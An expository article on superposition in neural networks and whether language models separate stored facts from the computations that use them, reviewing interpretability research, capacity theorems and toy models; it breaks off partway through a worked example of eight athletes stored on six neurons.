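# Superposition and the separation of memory from computation in neural networks

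## What it means to separate memory from computation

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. In the process it learns facts, such as the city where a bridge stands or the sport an athlete plays. It also learns general abilities, such as parsing a sentence, matching a pronoun to its noun, and combining two facts to infer a third. Both are stored in the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, and the design of a standard network does not assign some weights to knowledge and others to procedure.

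Superposition is one reason to doubt that anyone could separate a trained network's stored knowledge from the operations that use it. In superposition, a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so the properties overlap. Whether this overlap rules out the separation matters to people who want to correct or delete facts in a model without harming the rest of it, and to those who want to keep the facts in a table that needs few computing resources and use a smaller network.

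### Programs, data and weights

A word processor is a simple example of memory separated from computation. The document is data and the word processor is a program. The same program opens any document, and a user can delete a sentence without breaking the spelling checker. This separation doesn't require each sentence to be stored in one place. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) point out in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that a computer may scatter the parts of a sentence over many linked memory addresses, so that someone with a full listing of the memory would struggle to locate it. Someone who understood the addressing could still erase that sentence without changing any others.

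A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which computes a number from the numbers of its neighbours. Training adjusts the weights between the units until the outputs are right. The network has no obvious counterpart to the document or to the program. In a passage quoted by Ramsey and colleagues, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky wrote that people usually regard the weights as encoding the system's knowledge, and then that the weights play the part of the program in a conventional computer. Both descriptions fit, because when a network outputs "San Francisco", the weights produced the answer whether we say that the network looked it up or worked it out.

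### The parts of a transformer

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to the vector without overwriting anything. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and each token has its own.

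Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer), which works on one token at a time. At the current token, each attention head forms a query, compares it with a key at every earlier token, and copies over a mixture of those tokens' values, weighted toward the best-matching keys. In "A scared, winged creature", a head could carry the two adjectives over to "creature", making "fly" a more likely next word than "stroll". The MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer row of numbers, one per neuron. It then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the residual stream's width. After the last block, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next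 token.

Much of the talk about where language models keep their facts goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, and at the time few people had asked what they did. Leaving out a bias term, the output of such a layer for an input x is

y = Σᵢ ReLU(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where kᵢ is the row of weights leading into neuron i and vᵢ the row leading out of it. Read as a memory, kᵢ is a key, the match x · kᵢ decides how strongly the entry responds, and vᵢ is the value that the entry returns. These keys and values are fixed weights, whereas attention computes its keys and values afresh for every text. The formula differs from earlier designs for a trainable memory only in its nonlinearity: those designs used a softmax, which makes the responses add up to one.

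To find out what the entries hold, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, and sampled ten keys per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 text openings that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to find patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, often a shared last word, while those in the upper layers were more about topic, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. The team converted each value into a prediction of the next token and compared its top choice with the token that followed the key's most strongly activating opening. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and the match rate rose only to 3.5% in the layers above. This agreement is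 weak, but well above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing.

Two other measurements count against the idea that the layer works by retrieving single stored entries. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 entries at once. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual entry, so it came from the sum of the entries. The formula itself is not evidence either way, since one can write any MLP layer in this form, including one trained to add numbers. Its vocabulary is still in use, however. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same equation, with the biases restored, and calls knowledge retrieval one interpretation of it.

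Beckmann and Queloz give an idealised example of how an MLP layer might store a fact. Suppose the layer's first matrix combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one neuron that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. A single large weight in the second matrix, from that neuron to an output for "in San Francisco", then encodes the fact. This mapping from an entity to a stored attribute is called fact lookup. In real networks, properties seldom line up with single neurons. The second matrix instead has to map one direction, spread over many neurons, to an output with a strong component along another direction, and it has to use the same weights to do this for many other facts.

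### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. For example, one feature could be "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge" and another "is written in French". If feature i has direction wᵢ and is present to degree fᵢ, the activation vector is the sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, and one reads off feature i by measuring how far h extends along wᵢ. This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which made the subject prominent, discusses three working definitions of a feature without committing to any.

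A space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to each other. A network that represents more than m features in that space must let some of their directions overlap, and this is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adds a second condition, that a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Without this condition, any set of overlapping directions would qualify as superposition, even if no feature could be read from it.

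A simple example of superposition puts two features into one dimension, with h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either present or absent. A decoder that reads positive h as the first feature and negative h as the second is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel and it detects neither. If each feature is independently present 1% of the time, this happens for one in ten thousand inputs, and the decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance in each feature. A linear decoder can account for at most half. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning rarely present, and the decoder is nonlinear.

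The number of unit-length directions that fit into a space while staying within a fixed tolerance of a right angle to one another grows exponentially with the dimension. But the Welch bound, a classical inequality that Shi and colleagues reproduce, limits how small the largest overlap can be. Among 100,000 directions in 100 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine with an absolute value of at least about 0.1, which corresponds to about six degrees from a right angle. This rules out a claim by Grant Sanderson, repeated by Beckmann and Queloz, that 100 dimensions easily hold 100,000 directions at between 88 and 92 degrees to one another.

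A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation for such neurons, and superposition does produce them, but a neuron can be polysemantic without it. For example, if two features each have their own neuron, their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The first neuron's activation becomes (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second's becomes (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so both neurons respond to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and measuring h along (1, 1)/√2 returns exactly f₁.

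The rotation in this example makes no difference in the residual stream, where no operation treats individual coordinates specially. In the hidden layer of an MLP, however, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. Suppose only the second feature of the rotated pair is present. The activations are then −0.71 and 0.71. The ReLU turns the first into zero, and reading along the two feature directions then gives one half for each feature. The nonlinearity can therefore create interference between features whose directions are orthogonal, so features that are cleanly separated in one part of the network may not be in the next.

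### Three grades of factorization

A factorization here means a division of a network into one part that stores knowledge and another that operates on it. People who argue about whether such a division exists often have different divisions in mind, so it helps to sort the divisions by the experiment that would reveal each one.

Separation by location means that memory and computation use different neurons, weights or layers. Experimenters can test for it by setting neurons to zero. If one set of neurons holds the facts, zeroing that set should destroy the facts and leave the operations intact, while zeroing the neurons that perform the operations should do the opposite. They need both results because facts might be more fragile than operations such as grammar, and so fail first under any damage.

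Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, ran a deletion test on twenty open models. For each of 525 Wikipedia topics, they compared how strongly every MLP neuron responded to questions about the topic and to questions about five unrelated topics. They then switched off the neurons with the largest difference, from 10% to 50% of each layer, and compared the remaining accuracy on the two sets of questions. They measured specialization as the gap between these two accuracies, relative to the accuracy before the deletion. This measure correlated strongly with a model's overall accuracy on the topics (a correlation of 0.92). Part of the correlation could arise because a weak model starts near chance on multiple-choice questions, so its accuracy has little room to fall. But the pattern was similar when the models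 had to write out their answers, where guesses are rarely correct.

A larger limitation here is that both sets of questions asked for facts. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the model stores different topics separately, and is much weaker evidence on whether it separates facts from operations. The team also left the first five layers of every model unchanged, reasoning that early layers handle basic text processing and that damage there could ruin the model's ability to write. That choice already assumes that text processing and facts are roughly separated by location.

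Separation by direction is weaker. Memory and computation share neurons and weights but occupy different directions in activation or weight space, as the two features do in the rotated pair. The test for it is projection, which subtracts the component of an activation vector x along a unit-length direction u, leaving x − (x · u)u. The equivalent change to a weight matrix leaves its response to every input orthogonal to u unchanged. Under superposition, removing u also affects other features. A feature whose direction has cosine c with u loses a fraction c² of its squared length, which is 1% at a cosine of 0.1. A large set of facts will take up many directions, however, and removing k of m dimensions removes on average k/m of the squared length of a randomly placed feature. The projection test therefore measures how much damage operations suffer for a given loss of facts, rather than giving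 a yes or no answer.

It also matters that the network uses the direction and doesn't merely contain it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its statistical presence in the activations up to an account that predicts the network's behaviour in situations the account was not fitted to. A probe that reads a fact out of the activations supports a claim near the bottom of this scale, while a projection that changes behaviour through the expected pathway reaches the fifth level.

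Separation by replacement requires that the rest of the network work with different stored facts, which neither deletion nor projection can show. The test is to replace the stored facts while freezing everything else. Suppose an edit moves the Golden Gate Bridge to Rome. A network that passes will answer "Italian" when asked what language people speak around the bridge, using the same machinery that previously produced "English". A word processor passes the same test because it can open different documents without any change to the program. Freezing the rest is essential because retraining an entire network can change what it stores, even if its memory and computation aren't separate.

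Only some of these grades imply others. Memory that has its own neurons also has its own directions, because each neuron is an axis of the space, but the rotated pair shows that memory can have its own directions without having its own neurons. Replaceability is a separate requirement. A network might work well without certain facts and still be unable to use others written in their place, because they lack a common format. Conversely, the scattered sentences in the computer's memory are replaceable even though nobody could find them by inspection.

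### The connectionist debate

Philosophers debated a similar problem when networks had a handful of units. Hinton (1986) described distributed representation as a scheme in which a pattern of activity over many units stands for each entity, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. Tim van Gelder's thesis, *Distributed Representation*, defines distribution by "semantic superposition", the representation of several contents over the same resources. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* quotes him in 1991 as confident that this notion covers virtually all the paradigm cases. His idea is broader than the current one, since the rotated pair of features would count as superposed by his standard but not by today's. Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge sixteen statements such as "Dogs have fur" true or false,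 and then trained a second network on the same statements plus one more. The weights of the two differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added statement. Because every weight helped to encode many statements, they argued that it made no sense to ask whether a particular statement had played a part in a given answer, and that if human memory worked this way, there would be no such things as individual beliefs. They conceded that they could not exclude a hidden encoding in which each statement was separate, and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of finding one on their critics. Their argument was about whether facts are stored separately from one another. A network that blends its facts together could still keep them separate from its operations, if they sat in a store that another part of the network consulted.

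### The argument against a boundary

The case against any separation of memory from computation in a trained network has four premises.

1. A network holds more facts than it has neurons.
2. Facts therefore share neurons and weights.
3. The same neurons and weights also carry out general operations.
4. What memory and computation share cannot belong to one rather than the other.

From these it follows that no clean boundary between the two exists. Each premise has some plausibility, and each answers to different evidence.

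Testing premise 1 requires counting facts, and the count depends on what qualifies as a fact. The network of Ramsey and colleagues correctly classified "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false, though neither statement was in its training set, so it had not stored those answers. A fair count would include only arbitrary facts, such as which athlete plays which sport, which the network could not infer from a rule. The result also depends on whether facts are compared with neurons or with weights. The Ramsey network had four hidden units and 68 weights for sixteen statements, and the model that Geva and colleagues studied had 65,536 MLP neurons and about 134 million MLP weights. A network may well hold more facts than neurons but far fewer facts than weights. Measuring how many arbitrary facts a network can hold per weight would settle the matter.

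If premise 1 holds and every fact needs at least one neuron, then some neurons must be used for more than one fact. This argument doesn't extend to weights, so the second half of premise 2 needs separate support. That support could come from small networks that researchers can trace completely, or from deletion tests on large ones. The results of Hong and colleagues suggest that there is less sharing in stronger models, which would be odd if having more facts than neurons forced every network to share to the same extent.

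Evidence for premise 3 would have to show that the particular neurons or weights a network needs for its facts are also the ones it needs for grammar, arithmetic or inference. Showing that facts and operations occur in the same layer is not enough. Beckmann and Queloz describe MLP layers as both combining the features that attention has gathered and adding associated knowledge, often in superposition. Yet in their idealised case the first matrix does the combining and the second does the recalling, so the neuron between them is involved in both jobs but each weight in only one. A critic could reply that recognising the bridge is already part of recalling where it is.

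Premise 4 infers from sharing that there is no boundary, and as a general principle it is false. In the rotated pair, both neurons serve both features, yet the features are perfectly separable. The premise is sound for separation by location, but for separation by direction it holds only to the extent that the directions for facts and for operations overlap. Theory also sets limits on how much a network can compute with neurons shared in that way. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition is a noisy simulation of a much larger, sparser network with a neuron for every feature. If they are right, a boundary could exist in the larger network but appear blurred in the one that people can inspect. Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition try to find the hidden encoding that Ramsey and colleagues thought unlikely, by recovering the underlying features from a network's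 activations or its weights.

Projection and replacement experiments bear most directly on premise 4. Suppose an experimenter removed a model's knowledge of which sports a thousand athletes play, found its grammar and arithmetic intact, and then wrote in a different sport for each athlete, which the model used correctly in its reasoning. The premise would then have little support, no matter how many neurons the facts had shared. If grammar instead got worse with each fact removed, whichever directions the experimenter chose, the premise would look right for that network.

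## What theory says about storing facts and computing with shared neurons

### Why sparse features can share dimensions

The code h = f₁ − f₂ packs two features into one dimension, and how well it does so depends on how rare they are. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each feature is present independently with probability p, a decoder with one ReLU for h and another for −h leaves a fraction p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained. This is 11% when p = 0.1 and approaches zero as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained whatever p is, because the two features contribute equally to the variance of h.

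The alternative is to keep one feature and drop the other. At p = 1%, dropping a feature gives an expected squared error of about 0.01, even if the decoder always outputs the feature's mean. If both features share the dimension, the total expected squared error is 0.0002.

With more dimensions, some inputs can be recovered without error. Three features can be stored along unit directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, so that each pair of directions has a cosine of −1/2. If only one feature is present, reading along the other two directions gives negative numbers. A ReLU sets these to zero, and the decoder recovers the feature exactly. If all three features are equally present, their directions cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an input with no features.

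### From storing features to computing new ones

In these examples the decoder only returns values that went in. A network also has to compute features that were not in its input, such as whether two features are both present (their AND). No weighted sum of the two can do this, because a sum that gives zero for each feature alone also gives zero for both. But if b₁ and b₂ are 1 when their features are present and 0 otherwise, a single neuron can compute ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. The neuron that combines "Golden Gate" with "Bridge" in Beckmann and Queloz's example works like this.

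Let m now be the number of input features. They form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so a network with one neuron per pair would need about half a million neurons for a thousand features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that far fewer are enough when m is large and only a few features are present at once. In the paper's design, each neuron receives input from a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it responds whenever at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both features in a pair shows whether that pair is present.

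Some of these neurons also respond to other features, but the connection density keeps the resulting errors small. With d neurons, each feature connects to each neuron with probability (log m)²/√d. About (log m)⁴ neurons then connect to both members of a given pair, which is enough for a stable average. Only a fraction of about (log m)²/√d of those neurons also connect to any given third feature, and this fraction shrinks as the layer gets wider. A wide enough layer therefore brings the error below any chosen tolerance ε.

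The number of neurons the layer needs grows only as a power of log m if each feature arrives on its own input line, but roughly as √m, ignoring powers of log m, if the inputs are themselves in superposition. The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for inputs in superposition, but the theorem on single layers gives √m, and the exponent 2/3 belongs to a later theorem about deep networks. Shi and colleagues also report √m.

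These rates leave out large factors. For inputs on separate lines, the width is (log m)⁸/ε², and Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. With a tolerance ε of 0.1 and no further constants, the width is 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times the number of pairs. The theorem therefore establishes that sharing saves neurons once there are enough features, but not that today's networks are large enough to benefit from this particular design.

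When such layers are stacked, the errors of one layer feed into the next. Hänni and colleagues insert layers between them that reduce the errors in the encoding. A network of width about m^(2/3) can then run a logical circuit of width m with many layers, for all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for this result as a proof sketch.

A network does not have to learn weights of this kind. Hänni and colleagues also prove that, for every pair, a suitable linear readout can recover the AND from a wide enough layer with random weights. Successfully training a probe to detect a conjunction in a model's activations therefore does not show that the model uses that conjunction.

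### Why computing costs more than storing

The all-pairs layer treats every pair alike, so it contains no arbitrary facts. A network that looks up sports must map one pair of names to basketball and another to swimming, and its weights must record which pair goes with which sport. Adler and Shavit (2024) calculate how large a network must be to make choices of this kind in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*.

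Adler and Shavit consider a single network design that must be able to compute any list of N pairwise ANDs in any order, with the weights determining the list. N outputs have N! possible orders, and each order needs its own setting of the weights. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(N!) bits, which is about 18 million bits for a million outputs and grows as N log N. If every weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network consists of a fixed number of d-by-d matrices, d must grow at least as fast as √(N log N). Adler and Shavit show, with a harder proof, that the bound also holds if the network may be wrong on some fixed fraction of the inputs.

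Representing N features takes a much narrower layer than computing N functions. If only a few features are present at once, a number of dimensions proportional to log N is enough to record which ones. Doubling a layer's width therefore squares the number of features it can represent, but only about quadruples the number of functions it can compute.

This bound is compatible with the all-pairs result, even though that result uses far fewer than √N neurons. Since m features form about m²/2 pairs, a layer of √m neurons computes N ANDs with only about N^(1/4) neurons. This is possible because the all-pairs task is one fixed function, so no weights are needed to specify which function it is. As Shi and colleagues point out, Adler and Shavit's bound applies to a design that must work for every list and does not limit any one specialised function. Arbitrary facts are closer to Adler and Shavit's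 case. If no rule connects names with sports, every assignment of sports to names is equally plausible, and the weights have to specify the right one.

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to their bound. It uses about √N log N neurons, makes no errors when at most two inputs are present, and produces outputs that can feed another network of the same kind. It handles each input feature according to how many outputs the feature affects. Features that affect few outputs go to channels dedicated to particular outputs, and these channels share neurons. Shi and colleagues cite a later study that identified this routing in two-layer networks trained on pairwise ANDs, so training sometimes produces it.

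### Fact lookup as an AND

Fact lookup can be put in the same form. Many people are named Michael, including the basketball player Michael Jordan and the swimmer Michael Phelps. The vector for the token "Michael" can't represent every fact about all of them at once, so the model has to retrieve the relevant one. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", it needs to respond to the combination Michael AND Jordan AND sport. Hänni and colleagues' design can compute such three-way ANDs if the bias of each neuron is changed from −1 to −2. A model that stores more such facts than it has MLP neurons must compute more ANDs than it has neurons, so its fact retrieval would itself be computation in superposition.

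A network can look up an athlete's sport without an AND if names and sports line up. Each name adds something to the score of each sport, with "Jordan" favouring basketball and "Phelps" favouring swimming. This fails when names cross between sports. Suppose Ann Lee and Bea Cole play tennis, while Ann Cole and Bea Lee play golf. If each name adds a fixed amount to the score for tennis, the two tennis players' scores have the same sum as the two golfers' scores, because both sums contain the same four names. No threshold can then separate the tennis players from the golfers. The network needs neurons that respond to combinations of names, and it needs more of them the more often names cross.

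The theorems assume that each feature is either fully present or absent and that few are present at once. Hänni and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations, since real features may come in degrees and some may be present most of the time. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) proves that several mechanisms, including some that do not represent features as directions, are consistent with a width far below the number of features. Counting facts and neurons can therefore show that facts share neurons, but not how they share them.

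### How many facts fit into a weight

The argument still depends on a model knowing more facts than it has neurons. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Allen-Zhu and Li that language models can store roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter. An attribute with a thousand equally likely values takes about ten bits to specify, so storing it takes about five weights. At that rate, the MLP weights of the model that Geva and colleagues studied could hold about 27 million such facts, or about 400 per MLP neuron.

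This figure is an upper limit on what the model could know, not a count of what it does know. The model would reach it only if the training text contained that many facts and repeated them often enough, and if the weights did nothing else. Even a tenth of that capacity would be enough for forty facts per neuron, which makes the first premise of the argument against a boundary plausible.

A network can hold more ten-bit facts than it has neurons, but not more than it has weights, because at two bits per weight each fact takes up five weights' worth of capacity. In principle, a weight of very high precision could hold many facts. Adler and Shavit mention constructions that memorise Q arbitrary input–output pairs with about √Q parameters, which requires packing about √Q bits into each parameter. The measured capacity of two bits suggests that trained language models don't store information this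 densely. Facts therefore have to share neurons but don't have to share weights, though they may if training spreads each fact over many weights.

What a model recalls also depends on how common the subject is. Smith and colleagues asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers against bibliographic databases. Across the 16 models in their main analysis, model size and the number of published works on the topic together explained 60% of the variance in accuracy. Within single model families, these two factors explained 74% to 94%.

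Smith and colleagues interpret this pattern in terms of interference. On their account, a fact's signal grows with its frequency in the training text, while the noise from overlapping directions falls as the model gets larger. The model recalls the fact when its signal exceeds the noise. They acknowledge that their data fit this account but do not rule out others. Recall would also improve with size and frequency if small models never stored the rare facts.

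In three of the four families, accuracy rose with size at somewhat over half of a reference rate taken from their formula. They describe this as consistent with the models using about half of their parameters for abilities other than factual recall. However, the reference rate depends on two exponents set to one for convenience, and other values would give a different share. The estimate also doesn't show whether factual recall and the other abilities use different weights.

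### Whether training finds these solutions

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Elhage and colleagues gave an early example where it did, using a small network trained to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. When the features were sparse, the network learned to share neurons among them. As Shi and colleagues describe the result, a feature could wrongly excite another feature's output, but a second neuron inhibited that output, and the output's ReLU set any remaining negative value to zero.

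In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy model trained on the all-pairs AND task does not approach the theoretical limits. The setup restricted only the number of neurons and allowed plenty of parameters, so training put little pressure on the network to use fewer parameters.

Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model in 2025 that has caused more disagreement. It has 50 neurons and must output the ReLU of each of 100 features, which are usually zero and otherwise lie between −1 and 1. An obvious strategy is to give each of 50 features its own neuron and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than this strategy allows, so it appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

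*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traces the improvement to a side effect of the model's design. The model embeds its inputs along random directions that overlap slightly, and a residual connection carries them around the neurons to the output. The paper shows that this design is equivalent to training the 50 neurons to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M adds a little of the other inputs to each target. The network could lower its error by fitting the Mx term, without computing any more ReLUs.

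When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious strategy. A network trained with the mixture also lost its advantage when training continued without it, so the mixture did not merely help training find a better solution. The advantage grew with the size of M up to a point, and the directions the neurons read and wrote lay mostly in the 50 dimensions where M was largest. Bhagat and colleagues did not work out the full mechanism. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs.

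Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote that critique, later helped find a version of the model that does share its neurons. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, and with it the mixture. Trained on the usual squared error, the network still learned half of the features and ignored the others. Trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the best strategy without sharing neurons had a loss about 26 times as high. A fourth power penalises one large error far more than several small ones, so ignoring a feature greatly increases the loss. Every exponent they tried between 2.5 and 8 had the same effect.

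They also explained much of how this network works. Each feature activates five to seven of the 50 neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords. The output weights recognise a feature by its codeword. To test this, they took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on the codeword neurons of another feature whose codeword had the same length. In every case, the strongest output was the second feature's. Given the list of codewords, three numbers (the input weight for neurons in the codeword, the input weight for all others, and the scale of the output) are enough to build a network whose loss is 13% higher than the trained one's. Sharing neurons does introduce some error. Shi and colleagues report that the outputs rise with an average slope of about 0.81 where the correct slope is 1, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this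 to the way the network limits how much each feature leaks into the others' outputs.

The original model therefore probably does not compute in superposition, but a closely related model does because it uses a different loss. Language models train on another loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct token. This loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so it also penalises complete failures heavily. That might favour sharing neurons, but neither study tests this.

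Evidence from language models is indirect. A network that computes in superposition has to correct small errors, so small disturbances to its activations should have little effect on its output. Hänni and colleagues describe as weak evidence some experiments on the early language model GPT-2 small, in which the output barely changed when the activations were moved less than a certain distance. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer perturbation experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who report error correction specific to individual features.

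### Whether a lookup has intermediate steps

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind argues that pure memorisation, unlike long division, has no meaningful intermediate steps to follow. The team developed this argument after isolating five MLP layers that map athletes' names to sports in the model Pythia 2.8B, and failing to explain how the layers perform this lookup.

The team distinguishes microfeatures from macrofeatures. A microfeature describes an input in highly specific terms, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature describes it in general terms that many inputs share, such as "first name is George", and could be useful for generalising. In a pure memorisation task, earlier examples help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is. For instance, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help with guessing Donovan Mitchell's team.

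A pure memorisation task cannot have relevant macrofeatures, because a learner could use them to generalise. The network may still carry irrelevant ones. For example, Pythia's residual stream preserves "first name is George" throughout the five layers, but this does not determine the sport. Some combination of microfeatures must determine it.

For a finite list of athletes, one can always write such a combination. A neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge is equivalent to 3 × "is LeBron James" + 1 × "is Aaron Judge", and so on for everyone else on the list. This is a lookup table with one entry per athlete, and the network adds up many such tables. One can describe a neuron in an image classifier the same way, but it may also have a shorter description, such as "responds to a vertical edge on the left". The team claims that neurons in pure memorisation have no shorter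 description, so researchers could explain the whole algorithm only by listing every name with its answer.

Few real tasks are pure memorisation. Most English nouns form their plural with "s", so a learner has to memorise only exceptions such as "children". Two facts about the same entity may also be correlated, so that a network can store them more efficiently together than separately. The team calls such cases memorisation with rules of thumb. It expects to find macrofeatures behind the rule but not the exceptions. It considers the athletes' sports close to pure memorisation, but concedes that the last token of a name predicts the sport better than an uninformed guess, and that the model may also use the cultural origin of names.

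One weakness in the argument is that it assumes the answer becomes available only after the lookup. The team sets aside "plays basketball", which is also a macrofeature, for this reason. But a lookup that takes five layers could produce its answer gradually. If an early layer produced a rough estimate of the sport and later layers refined it, that estimate would be an intermediate state with a plain meaning.

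A mechanism can also be intelligible when its parts have no individual meaning. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, nothing about a feature explains why it has its particular codeword, and a code designed by hand to keep overlaps small performs about as well as the learned code with the same three numbers. The researchers could still explain how the network encodes a feature and reads it back. The DeepMind team allows for explanations of this sort, such as one in which each neuron is a weak, independent predictor and the network adds up the predictions. The team's concern is practical, since it knows of no efficient way to search through such hypotheses, and each one that fails has many close variants.

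Even if the argument is right, it does not count against a boundary between memory and computation. A printed telephone directory has no inner logic, yet it is easy to tell apart from the person who consults it. If part of a network can only be described as a table matching names to sports, and it does little else, that part is a good candidate for a memory.

### Separate circuits on shared neurons

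*Circuits in Superposition* (2024), by Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel of Apollo Research, extends the earlier results on logic gates and single functions to whole networks. It shows how to compress T small networks, whose tasks may be unrelated, into one large network that performs all the tasks, provided that only a few (k) are active on any input. If each small network has n parameters, the large one needs roughly k × T × n parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of tasks that fit therefore depends on the large network's number of weights, not its number of neurons.

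The design has to control interference in two places. The small networks occupy overlapping subspaces of the residual stream, so each picks up some of the others' signals. Making the large network wider reduces this. The small networks also share neurons, and two active tasks may need the same neuron to take different values. Bushnaq and Mendel therefore assign each neuron of a small network to several neurons in the large one and take the average, so an occasional conflict does little harm.

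Bushnaq and Mendel line up the layers of the small networks with those of the large one, but they note that this is only for convenience. If the large network has more layers than the small ones need, a single small circuit could be spread over many layers. Someone examining one layer would then see many half-finished computations. A test that looks for memory in particular layers could miss such a circuit or find only part of it.

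This construction also bears on the premise that parts shared by memory and computation cannot belong to one rather than the other. Almost every neuron in the large network serves many tasks, but the network's weights are a sum of T contributions, one from each small network. Subtracting one contribution removes that task and leaves the rest in place. If one small network looked up sports and another handled grammar, they could share all their neurons and still be separable in weight space. Recovering the contributions from the sum alone is harder, and Bushnaq and Mendel caution that real networks probably don't work exactly like their construction. They also say that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in the way that would encourage networks to work like this.

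Sparsity is a reasonable assumption for facts, since very few texts mention any given athlete. It is less reasonable for general operations, because a language model needs grammar at almost every token. The code with two features in one dimension illustrates why this matters. Let one feature be present with probability q and the other with a much smaller probability p. The ReLU decoder misreads both features whenever they occur together, so sharing the dimension gives an expected error of 2pq, while giving the dimension to the common feature and ignoring the rare one gives an expected error of about p. Sharing is better only if q is less than one half, no matter how rare the other feature is. This calculation is about storage and gives both features equal importance, so it is at most suggestive for a trained model, but it suggests that sharing works better between facts than between a fact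 and an operation that is nearly always active.

The theorems establish that looking up many facts is a computation and that the facts have to share neurons with one another. They don't address the third premise, that the neurons and weights which hold the facts also carry out general operations. A network could meet every bound with a few layers that only look up facts, hundreds per neuron, and other layers that handle grammar, arithmetic and inference.

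## Small networks and built fact stores

A network with a handful of neurons is small enough to write out in full, so one can check which neurons and weights each fact uses. Researchers have also built larger networks around a known list of facts. These allow a stricter test, because one can replace the list with a different one and see whether the rest of the network still works.

### Eight athletes on six neurons

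One example is a network that has to recognise the names of eight famous athletes, including Babe Ruth, Serena Williams, Peyton Manning, Lionel Messi and Michael Jordan. It has one input for each of the eight first names and one for each of the eight last names. It receives a first name and a last name, and should accept the pair only if both names belong to the same athlete.

A handcrafted solution with six neurons gives each athlete a three-digit binary code. Babe Ruth has 111, Peyton Manning 101 and Michael Jordan 000. Neurons 1 to 3 stand for a 1 in the first, second and third digit, and neurons 4 to 6 stand for a 0 in the same digits. Peyton Manning's code therefore uses neurons 1, 3 and 5. Each code uses three neurons, and four athletes share each neuron.

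Both of an athlete's names connect to the athlete's three neurons with weight 1, and each neuron has a bias of −1. Each neuron therefore computes an AND, as in the theorems on computation in superposition. Each active neuron adds 1 to a total, and the network accepts the pair of names if the total exceeds 2.5.

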